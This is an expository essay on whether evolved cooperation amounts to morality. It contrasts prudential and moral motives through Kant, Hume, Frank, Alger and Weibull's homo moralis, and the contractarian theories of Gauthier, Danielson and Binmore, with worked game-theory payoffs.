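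Choosing partners also undermines the assumption that similar players tend to meet. Barrett and colleagues point out that greedy people would seek out meek partners and avoid each other. They expect this to help a mixture of greedy and meek players survive, and D'Arms and colleagues found stable mixtures when players tended to meet those unlike themselves. If our ancestors chose partners this way, lost payoffs may not have been enough to make greedy people act fairly. Onlookers' anger might have been what made them do so. If it was, a model without anger would fail to explain even the fair behaviour.

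## Acting from self-interest and acting from a moral motive

If onlookers' anger made greedy people share fairly, some of those people were sharing only out of fear. Their motive was prudential, meaning they acted well because it served their own interest. Other people share because they care about the other person, or because they think it would be wrong to take more. All of them would demand five slices in divide-the-cake, so we cannot tell from the game which motive a player has.

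### The shopkeeper and the knave

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known example of this problem in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. Kant points out that we learn little about the man from this, because a merchant in a busy market needs a reputation for honesty. If he is honest only for the sake of business, he does what duty requires out of self-interest rather than from duty.

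In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume described a "sensible knave" who agrees that honesty is usually the best policy and cheats only when he can do so without getting caught or weakening the trust he depends on. Hume admitted that it would be hard to find an argument to convince such a man. He replied that honest people feel a revulsion against treachery, that knaves often go too far and get caught, and that even a successful knave gives up his integrity for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

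The knave is a problem for anyone who explains morality by the rewards of repeated cooperation. Someone who cooperates only because she expects to meet her partner again would start cheating him once she learned he was moving abroad.

### Four ways to give correct change

Suppose a child pays for a ten-euro toy with a twenty-euro note, thinking it is a ten. A vending machine would give her ten euros back because, like tit for tat, it follows a fixed rule and has no motive. A prudent shopkeeper would give her the change because her parents might notice and complain. A second shopkeeper might do it because he likes the child and doesn't want her to lose her pocket money. A third might dislike her, but think that the money is hers and that it would be wrong to keep it.

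Caring about the child is different from knowing how she will feel. Khan (2025), in *A commitment account of norm externalisation*, follows the philosopher Shaun Nichols in using psychopaths as an example. Psychopaths can work out what other people think and feel, but this ability is not enough to motivate them morally. A shopkeeper could likewise predict how upset the child will be and still keep her ten euros.

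Concern for others and a sense of duty are both moral motives in a broad sense, but philosophers disagree about whether both should be called moral. Kant thought that only duty should. Only the shopkeeper who acts from duty clearly meets Korsgaard's demand that moral agents assess their own motives. As *Questioning origins* argues, deciding which emotions are moral requires ethical assumptions. Biologists who report that moral motives evolved should therefore say which motives they mean.

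Real shopkeepers often have several motives at once. A man may deal honestly with a child because he likes her and also because he worries about what her parents would do if he cheated her. To find out whether he is honest only out of prudence, we have to ask what he would do if he had nothing to fear.

### Why a motive evolved and what the motive is

Even if cooperation evolved because it benefited those who cooperated, people need not cooperate for their own benefit. The evolutionary benefit is the ultimate explanation of the trait, while a person's motive is part of the proximate explanation. For example, people like cake because their ancestors got more energy, and left more descendants, if they liked sweet food. But someone who takes a second slice wants cake, not descendants, and may wish that it had fewer calories.

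Concern for others can work the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who sends a cheque to UNICEF for children in Darfur. The children will never repay her, and helping them does nothing to spread her genes. One possible explanation is that our ancestors rarely had friendly contact with outsiders, so almost anyone they helped was a relative or a likely partner. In those conditions, a general tendency to care about people in need would have worked well enough, and would have taken less effort than deciding each time who was worth helping. We may have inherited this tendency even though we now hear about strangers on other continents. (It is also possible that the donor's concern comes from moral reflection and is not an adaptation at all.)

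However, the distinction does not show that the donor is unselfish. Selection for profitable cooperation could have produced people who calculate, people who care, or people who act from habit. We need a further argument for why selection would favour caring over calculating.

### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that people who always pursue their own interests miss opportunities open only to people who don't. Suppose Ann can lend Ben some money to invest, and they will never meet again. If she refuses, each gets 1. If she lends it, Ben can either share the proceeds, so that each gets 3, or run off with everything, which gives him 5 and Ann 0.

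If Ann thinks that Ben cares only about money, she expects him to run off with hers, so she doesn't lend it and both get 1 point. Ben can't solve this by promising to share, because she knows he would gain by breaking his promise. But if he would feel too guilty to cheat her, and she can see this, she will lend him the money and he will get 3 points. His guilt stops him from taking another 2 points, but without it she wouldn't have lent him the money and he would have got only 1.

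Anger can help in a similar way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or refuse. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A player who only wants money will accept a very small share, so she can expect small offers. A player known for her temper can expect larger offers, even though she loses money whenever she refuses an offer out of anger.

Frank's argument works only if others can recognise these emotions. Suppose lenders trust a share h of honest borrowers and a share c of dishonest ones. Honest borrowers average a payoff of 1 + 2h and dishonest ones 1 + 4c, so honest borrowers do better only if h is more than twice c. If lenders trust 80 percent of honest borrowers and 30 percent of dishonest ones, honest borrowers average 2.6 and dishonest ones 2.2. If dishonest borrowers learn to look sincere and lenders trust half of them, their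 average rises to 3. Frank expected most populations to contain both types. When nearly everyone is honest, people stop checking carefully, and dishonest people can spread until checking becomes worthwhile again.

Experiments have tested how well people can recognise honesty. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let strangers talk for half an hour before playing a prisoner's dilemma, and found that they predicted one another's choices better than chance. But people can trust the wrong signs. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* reports that those who reject dropping a person in front of a runaway trolley to stop it seem more generous in economic games than they really are. If partners eventually learned this, rejecting this option would no longer make anyone a more attractive partner.

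Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) argue in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* that games like Ann and Ben's are a better guide to human morality than the prisoner's dilemma. Commitment can be advantageous even if players never meet again and are no more likely than anyone else to meet players of their own type. It could explain vengefulness as well as honesty and a sense of responsibility, so selection for commitment does not favor moral motives in particular.

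A sceptic might say that Ben is still acting out of self-interest, because he shares the money to avoid feeling guilty. We could test this by offering him a pill that would remove the guilt. If he only wants to avoid guilt, he should take the pill and keep the money. If he refuses because he doesn't want to cheat Ann, avoiding guilt was not his whole motive. He isn't sharing to win her trust either, since he already has her money and will never see her again.

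### Why real concern might protect a reputation

In *Moral Reputation* (2012), Dan Sperber and Nicolas Baumard argue that real concern can be useful even if people are poor at reading faces. In their view, our ancestors competed to be chosen as partners, and anyone with a bad reputation risked being left out. The knave plans to cheat only when nobody will find out. Sperber and Baumard think this is dangerous, because people often misjudge whether they will be caught.

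Suppose the knave gains 10 by cheating but loses cooperation worth 1,000 if he is caught. Cheating is in his interest only if the chance of getting caught is below 1 percent. When he takes money from the till believing nobody sees him, he has to be right more than 99 times out of 100. The loss can be so large because people gossip, and because they may learn more about a man from one theft he thought was secret than from years of honesty in public. Someone who really cares about others doesn't take the money and never has to estimate the risk.

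But a cautious knave could also avoid the risk by deciding never to cheat, and he would then be honest out of self-interest. To explain why real concern would do better, we need to find a disadvantage in calculation itself. Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak suggested one in 2015. In their model, a player can check how much she would lose by helping before she decides, and her partner can see whether she checked. A partner who sees her check may leave, because she will probably refuse when she would lose a lot. We react similarly when, before agreeing to help us move house, a friend asks how long it will take.

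This is a good reason to expect selection to limit calculation when others can notice it, but a weaker reason to expect concern for others, because someone who helps out of habit doesn't calculate either. But concern also makes people notice when others need help in unfamiliar ways, which a habit might not cover.

### *Homo moralis*

Frank, like Sperber and Baumard, chose a motive and explained why it might benefit the people who have it. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull instead allowed almost any preferences to compete. In their model, people inherit preferences from parents or teachers, act on them, and pass them on more successfully if their payoffs are higher. People cannot see what their partners want, so Frank's mechanism cannot work. But matching is assortative: people with the same preferences are more likely to meet than they would be by chance.

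Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, found that selection favours a mixture of selfishness and what they call morality. A person with these preferences, whom they call *homo moralis*, chooses as if to maximise

(1 − k) × (her own payoff) + k × (her payoff if the other player did the same as her).

Here k is her degree of morality, a number from 0 to 1. If k is 0, she cares only about her own payoff. If k is 1, she does whatever would be best for her if everyone did it, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's rule that we should act only on principles that we could will as universal laws. With the standard payoffs, she values her options like this:

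| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3(1 − k) + 3k = 3 | 0(1 − k) + 3k = 3k |
| She defects | 5(1 − k) + 1k = 5 − 4k | 1(1 − k) + 1k = 1 |

Cooperating with a cooperator is at least as good as defecting if 3 ≥ 5 − 4k, which means k ≥ 1/2. Against a defector, the threshold is only 1/3. If k is 0.4, she therefore cooperates with a defector and defects against a cooperator, which is the opposite of reciprocity.

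The threshold of 1/2 applies if a player must choose one move or the other. If players can also randomize between them, cooperation increases more gradually as k rises. According to the working paper by Alger and Weibull (2012), a population with these preferences always defects if k is at most 1/4 and always cooperates if k is at least 2/3. In between, each player cooperates with probability (4k − 1)/(1 + k), which is 2/3 when k is 1/2.

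Tit for tat also needs a value of 2/3, but for the chance of another round. The values match because the same gain is weighed against the same loss. A player who defects once against tit for tat gains 2 now but loses 3 in the next round, if there is one. When *homo moralis* considers cooperating slightly less often with a cooperator, she weighs a gain at the rate of 2 against k times a loss at the rate of 3. She counts that loss because she imagines the other player doing the same, rather than because she expects it in the next round.

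Suppose a rare defector appears in a population of cooperators and meets another defector with probability r. It gets 5 from a cooperator and 1 from another defector, so its average payoff is 5(1 − r) + r = 5 − 4r. This is the value of defecting in the table, with r in place of k. A resident whose k equals r therefore rejects exactly those moves that would make a rare newcomer less successful than the residents, and in general selection favours this value of k.

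Alger and Weibull calculate r for several situations. For full siblings who each take their preferences from one of their parents at random, r is 1/2, and for half-siblings it is 1/4. If business graduates find partners among their former schoolmates a fifth of the time and otherwise at random, r is 1/5. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) emphasises that when all pairs form at random, r is 0 and the result is ordinary selfishness. The same person could have a different k in each part of her life, and be fairly moral with her sister but selfish in a market.

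### A motive or a description of choices

It is not obvious that *homo moralis* has a moral motive. Fosgerau and Weibull (2026), in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, say that she does and describe her as wanting to do the right thing. They point out that k is a preference, not a belief that other people will copy her.

In their model, the same preferences can also lead to different behaviour. Suppose a product costs 30 euros and does 10 euros' worth of environmental damage, spread over a large population. A selfish consumer buys it if it is worth more than 30 euros to her. If k is 1/2, a moral consumer adds half the damage and buys it only if it is worth more than 35 euros to her. Now suppose the government adds a tax of 10 euros and divides the revenue equally among everyone. The price is then 40 euros, and the revenue makes up for the damage. If the moral consumer knows this, she buys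 the product whenever it is worth more than 40 euros to her, just like the selfish one. Her moral preferences haven't changed, but we can no longer tell the two consumers apart by what they buy.

This interpretation treats the formula as something in the consumer's mind, which economists usually avoid. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, calls preferences the proximate driver of behaviour, but adds that economists do not take the idea of maximising utility literally. A utility function describes mathematically which options someone chooses. She also notes that the formula came out of the mathematics and got its Kantian name afterwards. In the working paper, Alger and Weibull write that *homo moralis* acts "as if" she had a sense of morality, and that their theory does not address proximate causes.

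The theorem cannot settle the question, because it allows for people who behave like *homo moralis* for other reasons. An altruist might do so because she adds some fraction of the other player's payoff to her own. If people can randomize their moves, a population of altruists who count the other's payoff at half its value will cooperate two-thirds of the time. A population of *homo moralis* with a k of 1/2 will cooperate just as often, though its members consider what would happen if both players did the same, whereas the altruists care about the other player.

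Altruists and *homo moralis* behave differently in some games. *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2023) disputes the apparent implication of Alger and Weibull's result that *homo moralis* would win in these games. In some games, the players' choices never settle into an equilibrium, and *homo moralis* is then stable by definition. Alger and Weibull acknowledged this and compared it to winning by "walk over". Akdeniz and colleagues tried to fix the problem by letting players randomise their moves. One way of doing so preserved the difference in behaviour but let altruists invade. Another protected *homo moralis*, but every equilibrium among *homo moralis* was then also an equilibrium among altruists. The mathematics therefore gives no reason to think that selection favours a Kantian motive over concern for others.

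Even if someone asks what would happen if everyone acted like her, she may not learn what is right. Alger and Weibull credit Ariel Rubinstein with a game that fits this story. Two people are camping. If one fetches water while the other looks after the fire, the one by the fire gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both stay by the fire, each gets 1/2, and if both go for water, the fire goes out and they get nothing. A visitor arrives in a country where everyone always stays by the fire. A selfish visitor fetches water because 1 is more than 1/2, and her host gets 2. An altruist would fetch it too. A visitor with a k of 1 knows that it would be bad if everyone always fetched water, so she fetches it only 40 percent of the time. Her host then gets 1.1 on average, and she gets 0.7 instead of 1.

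The formula can also miss things that matter to people. If payoffs are sums of money, *homo moralis* considers only how much each person would get. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* points out that such preferences cannot explain several experimental findings. For example, people may choose differently if an option is described as stealing, even though the sums are the same.

The utility function could fit several motives. It describes a moral motive if the person actually considers what would happen if others did the same, and acts on the answer because she thinks it would be unfair to make an exception for herself. But it would fit equally well if she had learned the right choices by heart. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on choices that fit the formula, but we can't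 tell from this alone whether the model has a motive.

### Moral worth

Even when we know someone's motive, we may disagree about whether she deserves moral credit for acting on it. Philosophers call this the question of an act's moral worth. Kant imagined a man who enjoys making others happy and helps them out of sympathy. He thought this man deserved praise and encouragement, but that his acts had no true moral worth. They would have it only if his own troubles destroyed his sympathy and he kept helping from duty.

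This sounds harsh, but Kant's reason was that sympathy leads people to do the right thing only when the sympathetic act happens to be right. The philosopher Barbara Herman imagines someone who sees a man struggling with a heavy load at the back door of a museum late at night and kindly helps him carry it. The man may be stealing a painting, and a person with a sense of duty would first consider whether she ought to help.

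Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits have defended a rival view, on which an act has moral worth if the person does it for the reasons that make it right, even if they don't think about duty. Arpaly's main example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong, because he thinks of it as stealing from Jim's owner. On Kant's view, Huck deserves no credit, since he is going against what he thinks is his duty. Arpaly thinks he does deserve credit, because he is responding to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping Jim right.

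A Kantian can reply that Huck may have helped Jim only because they were friends. If he would have turned in a stranger, he was not responding to something that everyone in Jim's position has. This is a reasonable doubt about Huck, but it does not favour duty over concern in general. It shows that defenders of Arpaly's view need to know exactly what a person's concern responds to. Michael Stocker's example counts against relying on duty alone. If you are in hospital and learn that a friend visited you only because he thought he ought to, you will probably be disappointed.

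Neither view gives the prudent shopkeeper any credit, because his profits are not what makes it right to return the child's money. Arpaly's view gives credit to the shopkeeper who likes the child if he returns the money for her sake. But if he would cheat a child he didn't like, his motive is less admirable than it first seemed. *Homo moralis* is harder to assess because both parts of her utility are payoffs to herself, one real and one imaginary. If she cooperates because of what she would get in the imaginary case, she is not obviously responding to the other person's interests. But she may be responding to fairness if she uses the imaginary case to check that she isn't making an exception for herself.

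On both views, the motive's evolutionary origin does not decide whether an act has moral worth. Ben's reason for sharing the money can be that Ann trusted him, even if this motive evolved because honesty made his ancestors popular. The origin can still give us reason for suspicion. If concern for others evolved because it attracted useful partners, we should check whether people also feel it towards those who are no use to them.

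### Where the motives come apart

Behavior in a known last round can help distinguish self-interest from a moral motive. A self-interested player should defect there because she has no future cooperation to lose. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker (1986) had students play many ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. With experience, the students typically learned to cooperate until shortly before the end and then defect. Much of their earlier cooperation was therefore probably self-interested.

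However, a player can cooperate in the last round without a moral motive. Tit for tat does so whenever the other player cooperated in the previous round, because its rule doesn't depend on when the game ends. A person may also do so out of habit. We could learn more by changing something that matters to one motive but not to another. If a player learns that her partner will give the money away to someone who doesn't need it, concern for her partner might no longer lead her to cooperate, but she might still do so because she had promised.

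Self-interest and a moral motive can also lead to different actions when no one is watching. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, and uses it to seduce the queen and kill the king. Glaucon suggests that anyone would do much the same. Experimenters can offer people a milder temptation in the dictator game, in which one person divides some money and the other has to accept the division. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) set up this game so that not even the experimenters could know who gave what. About two-thirds of the people dividing the money kept all of it.

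We should be careful about what we conclude from this, because keeping money that an experimenter has handed you is not cheating, and someone who does so may still return a lost wallet. Those who gave may also have doubted that their choice was secret. If Sperber and Baumard are right, people have good reason to be cautious about promises of secrecy, as they are. To tell a moral motive from a prudential one, we therefore need to know how someone acts when she herself believes that nobody will find out.

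The third place is an encounter with someone who can neither return a favour nor punish an injury. The dictator game is useful here too, because we can compare it with the ultimatum game, in which the other player can refuse an offer. Robert Forsythe and colleagues (1994) found that people gave less when the other player could not refuse, but that many still gave something. Fear of refusal seems to explain some, but not all, of their generosity in the ultimatum game.

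*Homo moralis* also gives money in the dictator game. Alger and Weibull explain that she chooses a rule for both roles before she knows which one she will have, so she has a reason to be generous in case she is the recipient. This reasoning works for a rich person who might have been poor. It doesn't obviously extend to someone whose place the giver could never have taken, and Alger and Weibull leave open what happens when the two sides are truly unequal, as parents and young children are. A person who cares about the child for the child's own sake doesn't need to imagine their roles reversed.

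## Theories that identify morality with mutual advantage

Most of the objections so far assume that moral conduct requires blame, guilt or concern for other people as well as a good pattern of behaviour. Contractarians instead hold that moral rules are the rules self-interested people would accept because everyone does better under them. Suppose two villages stop stealing each other's boats because each is tired of losing its own. Someone who thinks morality requires concern for others will call this a useful truce, but a contractarian can call the ban a moral rule because both villages gain from it.

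Contractarians can therefore accept the claim that morality consists in evolved cooperation more easily than anyone else discussed so far. If a rule is moral because it benefits everyone, it doesn't matter whether it came from reasoning, copying successful neighbours or natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* traces the view to Thomas Hobbes and distinguishes it from contractualism, which comes from Kant. Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon assume that we must be able to justify our rules to each person, whereas contractarians try to make no moral assumptions.

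Theorists who identify morality with mutual advantage still disagree about which kinds of cooperation qualify. David Gauthier developed the best-known modern version of the theory in *Morals by agreement* (1986). Elder (1993) explains in a review essay that Gauthier considered tit for tat morally neutral, because a player who uses it never limits the pursuit of her own interest. She cooperates now to gain later. Gauthier thought that morality begins when people give up a gain they could safely take.

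### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

Hobbes imagined a "Foole" who sees the point of making agreements but asks why he should keep one when he would gain by breaking it. Hobbes answered that people need a ruler strong enough to punish cheats. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) describes Gauthier's aim as giving the Foole a moral answer instead of a political one.

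Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever is best for himself. A constrained maximizer cooperates on fair terms with people she expects to do the same, even when she could do better by cheating them, and defects against everyone else. Unlike a self-interested player of the repeated game, she keeps her word to a partner she will never meet again.

Like honesty in Frank's theory of commitment, this disposition can benefit the people who have it only if others can detect it. Gauthier assumed that others can sometimes detect it, because people are "translucent" rather than transparent or opaque.

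We can work out how translucent they need to be. Suppose a player gets 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if both defect, and 0 if the other player exploits her. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one into cooperating. In all other cases, both players defect.

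A straightforward maximizer gets at least 1/3. With probability rq he meets a constrained maximizer and fools her, which gives him an extra 2/3. On average he gets

1/3 + (2/3)rq.

A constrained maximizer starts from 1/3 too. With probability rp she meets and recognises one of her own kind and gains 1/3. With probability (1 − r)q she meets a straightforward maximizer who fools her, and she loses 1/3. On average she gets

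1/3 + (1/3)rp − (1/3)(1 − r)q.

If we subtract 1/3 from both averages and multiply by 3, we find that she does better when

rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq.

Moving the terms with q to the right gives rp > (r + 1)q, or

p/q > (r + 1)/r.

If half the population are constrained maximizers, r is 1/2 and the right-hand side is 3, so constrained maximizers do better only if they recognise each other more than three times as often as straightforward maximizers fool them. Suppose they recognise each other 60 percent of the time. If they are fooled 10 percent of the time, they average about 0.42 and straightforward maximizers about 0.37. If they are fooled 30 percent of the time, straightforward maximizers do better, averaging about 0.43 to their 0.38.

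The ratio must exceed 11 if only a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, and it must exceed 2 even if nearly everyone is. This threshold also depends on the payoffs. As Elder notes, cooperation is rational when its payoff is nearly as high as that of cheating. If mutual cooperation had a payoff of only 4/9, a constrained maximizer would gain just 1/9 from it, while a cheat would still gain 2/3. The ratio would then have to exceed 6 even if almost everyone were a constrained maximizer.

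The condition can also be written as r > q/(p − q). With a recognition rate of 60 percent and a deception rate of 10 percent, the disposition is advantageous once more than a fifth of the population have it. If people inherit dispositions or copy successful neighbours, constrained maximizers will spread if they start above that share and die out if they start below it. Like tit for tat, the disposition can stay common more easily than it can become common.

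Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, suggests that Gauthier's argument may work only for a single actor who joins a population that simply follows rules. The formula treats r, the proportion of constrained maximizers, as fixed. But if everyone else is also working out which disposition would benefit them more, r depends on what they decide, and each may decide to be a straightforward maximizer because she expects the others to be. This matters less to an evolutionary theorist, whose players do simply follow rules they inherited or copied. However, the calculation then explains only why constrained maximizers might spread, whereas Gauthier wanted to show that it is rational to become one.

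### Whether a useful disposition makes the act rational

MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sets out the argument in two steps. The first is that it is rational to acquire the disposition because people who have it can expect the highest payoff. The second is that it is rational to act on the disposition once someone has it.

Critics have mostly attacked the second step. Suppose a man protects his house by becoming the sort of person who would blow it up if a burglar broke in. Burglars hear about this and stay away, so the disposition serves him well. But if a burglar who hasn't heard about it breaks in, blowing up the house would still be stupid. Gauthier has to explain why it is any less stupid to keep an agreement with someone who has already done her part and can do nothing more for you.

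In the 1990s, Gauthier answered that a person should carry out a plan only if she is still doing better than if she had never adopted it. This condition separates the two cases. The man with the explosives would be doing worse, while the constrained maximizer gets 2/3 instead of the 1/3 she would have got without the agreement. But she could now get 1 by cheating, and a straightforward maximizer will ask why she should compare 2/3 with that 1/3 rather than with the 1 she can get now.

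Jean Hampton raised a similar problem for Hobbes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies to Gauthier. If rational people can't cooperate before an agreement because each would gain by cheating, the same reasoning should lead them to cheat afterwards. Hampton thought that people who valued one another only for what they could get would probably break their agreements, unless they already had some natural inclination to morality. If she is right, sympathy and guilt have to exist before the contract, and contractarians have to explain where these feelings come from.

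Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, objects that Gauthier does not explain how people come to internalise the disposition, and proposes that they do so through conventions. People who deal with each other repeatedly settle into conventions, which make cooperation worthwhile and help them learn whom they can trust. This account is more realistic than Gauthier's, but it returns to the repeated game, where people may cooperate in order to get more later.

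### Danielson's programs

In *Artificial Morality*, the philosopher Peter Danielson (1992) agreed with Gauthier that the test of moral behaviour is a single encounter with no prospect of future gain. He tested the idea with computer programs. Philipps (1994) explains in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* that each program could find out its opponent's strategy before choosing a move, so it could take into account how the opponent would respond to cooperation or defection.

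In this setting, Gauthier's constrained maximizer becomes a "conditional cooperator", which cooperates with any program that will cooperate with it, including one that cooperates with everybody. Danielson objected that you gain by defecting against a program that will cooperate whatever you do. His "reciprocal cooperator" therefore cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. In Philipps's comparison, a conditionally cooperative merchant always sells at a fair price, while a reciprocally cooperative one does so only if the customer bargains.

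With Philipps's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each program in the left-hand column scores as follows:

| | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a reciprocal cooperator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always defects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
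| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The reciprocal cooperator does best if all four are equally common. This assumes that two reciprocal cooperators will cooperate with each other, but Philipps points out that their rule does not determine whether they will. Each would exploit a partner that cooperated first, so neither can safely go first. If they both defect, the last 2 in the bottom row becomes a 1 and the average falls to 1.75, the same as the conditional cooperator's. The reciprocal cooperator then does better than the conditional one only while it is rarer than the trusting programs it exploits. To avoid this, Philipps suggests that two players with the same rule should cooperate by default when the rule leaves their moves open. Danielson had proposed a narrower version of this default.

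Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Danielson defended it by looking at the whole population. Conditional cooperators help unconditional cooperators to survive, but defectors survive by exploiting unconditional cooperators. In the table, a defector scores 3 against an unconditional cooperator and only 1 against anyone else. Reciprocal cooperators drive out the unconditional cooperators, and the defectors then die out too. Gauthier compared this to a farmer killing the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes will starve.

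Philipps replies by replacing the rabbits with people. Nobody would accept a policy of ruining careless investors so that swindlers had no one left to cheat. The defence shows at most that a community has fewer cheats once it has no trusting members. That doesn't justify cheating them, especially since we could warn them or refuse to deal with the cheats.

A contractarian can also condemn the reciprocal cooperator without appealing to sympathy. The unconditional cooperator gets 0 from it but would get 1 if both defected, so it has no reason to accept a rule that permits this treatment. The reciprocal cooperator still had the highest score, which shows that a rule can win in competition without being one that everyone could accept. Contractarians who care about acceptance therefore can't call a form of cooperation moral just because it evolved.

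The contractarian standard can help identify exploitation that a standard based only on people's concern for each other might miss. Suppose a woman looks after her parents, husband and children, gets little help from any of them, and doesn't complain because she loves them. Judged only by her concern for others, she is doing well. A contractarian will object that her family is taking advantage of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gauthier made this argument about exploitative relationships, and that some feminist philosophers have developed it. Susan Dimock adds that if people's affection for others counted in the bargain, women who had learned from childhood to put others first would settle for worse terms.

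Philipps doubts that Danielson found the point where reason and morality meet. A player can cooperate or defect unconditionally, which gives two rules. There are four rules for responding to another player's move, 16 for responding to one of those four rules, and 65,536 for responding to one of the 16. One of the 65,536 is to refuse to deal with reciprocal cooperators. Someone can always respond at a higher level, where the rational choice and the moral one may differ again.

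Philipps also questions whether exploiting trusting people is rational in the long run, since bargaining takes time. He cites Max Weber's account of American department stores, which succeeded because customers could rely on low fixed prices and didn't need to haggle. Weber thought the policy began for religious and moral reasons. Evolution does not single out one kind of reciprocity. Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, notes that a wide variety of reciprocal strategies pass an evolutionary test based on work by the economists Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan.

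### Bargaining over the terms

In the games above, two cooperators always get the same payoff, but in real agreements people also have to decide who gets how much. Suppose Ann can grow 10 sacks of grain on her own and Ben can grow 50, but together they can grow 100. Ben won't accept less than 50, which leaves at most 50 for Ann, and Ann won't accept less than 10, which leaves at most 90 for Ben. Each could therefore gain up to 40 sacks by cooperating.

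Gauthier proposed a principle called minimax relative concession. For each possible division, we work out what fraction of their possible gain each person gives up, and we choose the division where the largest fraction is smallest. If Ann gets 30 sacks of grain and Ben gets 70, each gives up half of their possible gain, and any other division would make one of them give up more. They share the benefits of cooperation equally, but Ben still ends up with more than twice as much as Ann.

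Whether that is fair depends partly on how Ben got the stronger position. Suppose he had stolen Ann's plough, and each could have grown 30 sacks alone if he hadn't. Without the theft, the same principle would have given them 50 each. For such cases, Gauthier added a condition, based on John Locke, that nobody may bring to the bargain an advantage he gained by making others worse off. Without a condition like this, the contract would follow what John Rawls called the principle "to each according to his threat advantage".

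Critics ask where the condition comes from, since it looks like a moral rule that applies before anyone has agreed to anything. Gauthier answered that people will not reliably keep an agreement forced on them. This gives Ben a good reason to return the plough if he needs Ann's willing cooperation, but not if she would starve without him, because she will then keep even a bad agreement. The condition also does not correct differences in talent and strength. People who can neither help nor harm the others, such as some severely disabled people, are left out of the bargain, which many critics consider reason enough to reject the theory.

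### Binmore and the folk theorem

The economist Ken Binmore developed a contractarian theory that needs neither Locke's condition nor constrained maximizers, mainly in *Playing Fair* (1994), *Just Playing* (1998) and *Natural Justice* (2005). He treats life in a society as a repeated game. A moral rule can last only if it is part of an equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only her own behaviour. The police officers and judges who enforce the rules are members of society too, so they need their own reasons to do their jobs.

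Binmore argued that Gauthier was trying to prove something impossible, because a rational player always defects in a single prisoner's dilemma. If players can first choose a disposition and show it to each other, they are playing a different game. With perfect recognition, two players who both choose to be constrained maximizers get a payoff of 2/3 each, and any other pair gets 1/3 each. Nobody can lose by choosing to be a constrained maximizer, so this game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Binmore called Gauthier's reasoning the "transparent disposition fallacy".

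Gauthier's argument can work even if recognition is imperfect. With his payoffs, constrained maximizers must recognise each other at least twice as often as cheats fool them. Whether people can do this is an empirical question. In Frank's experiments, people predicted each other's choices better than chance, but that alone is not enough to meet the condition.

Binmore can therefore accept reciprocity in repeated games as part of morality where Gauthier and Danielson could not. But repetition makes too many arrangements stable. According to the folk theorem, if another round is likely enough, players can sustain any possible average payoffs that give each of them more than they could guarantee for themselves. In Axelrod's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee 1 point a round by always defecting, so any possible pair of average payoffs above 1 can be the outcome of an equilibrium.

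Suppose Ann cooperates in every round and Ben cooperates only in odd-numbered rounds. If either departs from this pattern, the other defects for the rest of the game. Ben averages (3 + 5)/2 = 4 points a round and Ann averages (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. If the chance of another round is 0.9, Ann can expect about 15.8 points in total. Defecting in the first round would give her 5 points and then 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 14. If she waits until the second round to defect, she can expect 10 points from then on, compared with about 14.2 if she keeps to the pattern. Ann therefore does best by keeping to the pattern, even though Ben exploits her every other round.

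Both also do better than the 10 points each would get if they always defected. Ann could not get more without Ben getting less. The arrangement is stable, efficient and mutually advantageous, but most people would call it unfair. Anyone who identifies morality with mutually beneficial cooperation must either accept the arrangement as moral or add something to the theory.

Binmore thinks that our sense of fairness evolved because a society needs some way to choose among its many equilibria, as drivers need to choose a side of the road. Demanding half in Skyrms's divide-the-cake game is a simple example of using fairness to choose an equilibrium. More generally, Binmore thinks people use something like Rawls's original position, in which they choose an arrangement without knowing which place in it they will have. If Ann and Ben were equally likely to end up in either role, they would choose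 steady cooperation, because each could expect 3 points a round from it and only (4 + 1.5)/2 = 2.75 from the unequal arrangement. Binmore suggests that this way of thinking began when hunters shared food. A hunter who didn't know who would be lucky the next day had good reason to agree to share.

This account is plausible for hunters whose luck varies, but less so for people who know that they will always be strong. Binmore does not claim that fairness is independent of power. To compare two places in society, people need a standard for weighing one person's gains against another's, and he thinks social evolution shapes that standard. He argues that if people applied the same fairness norm to the same problem for long enough, they would end up with the division they would have reached by bargaining without the norm. Fairness would then matter mainly for new problems.

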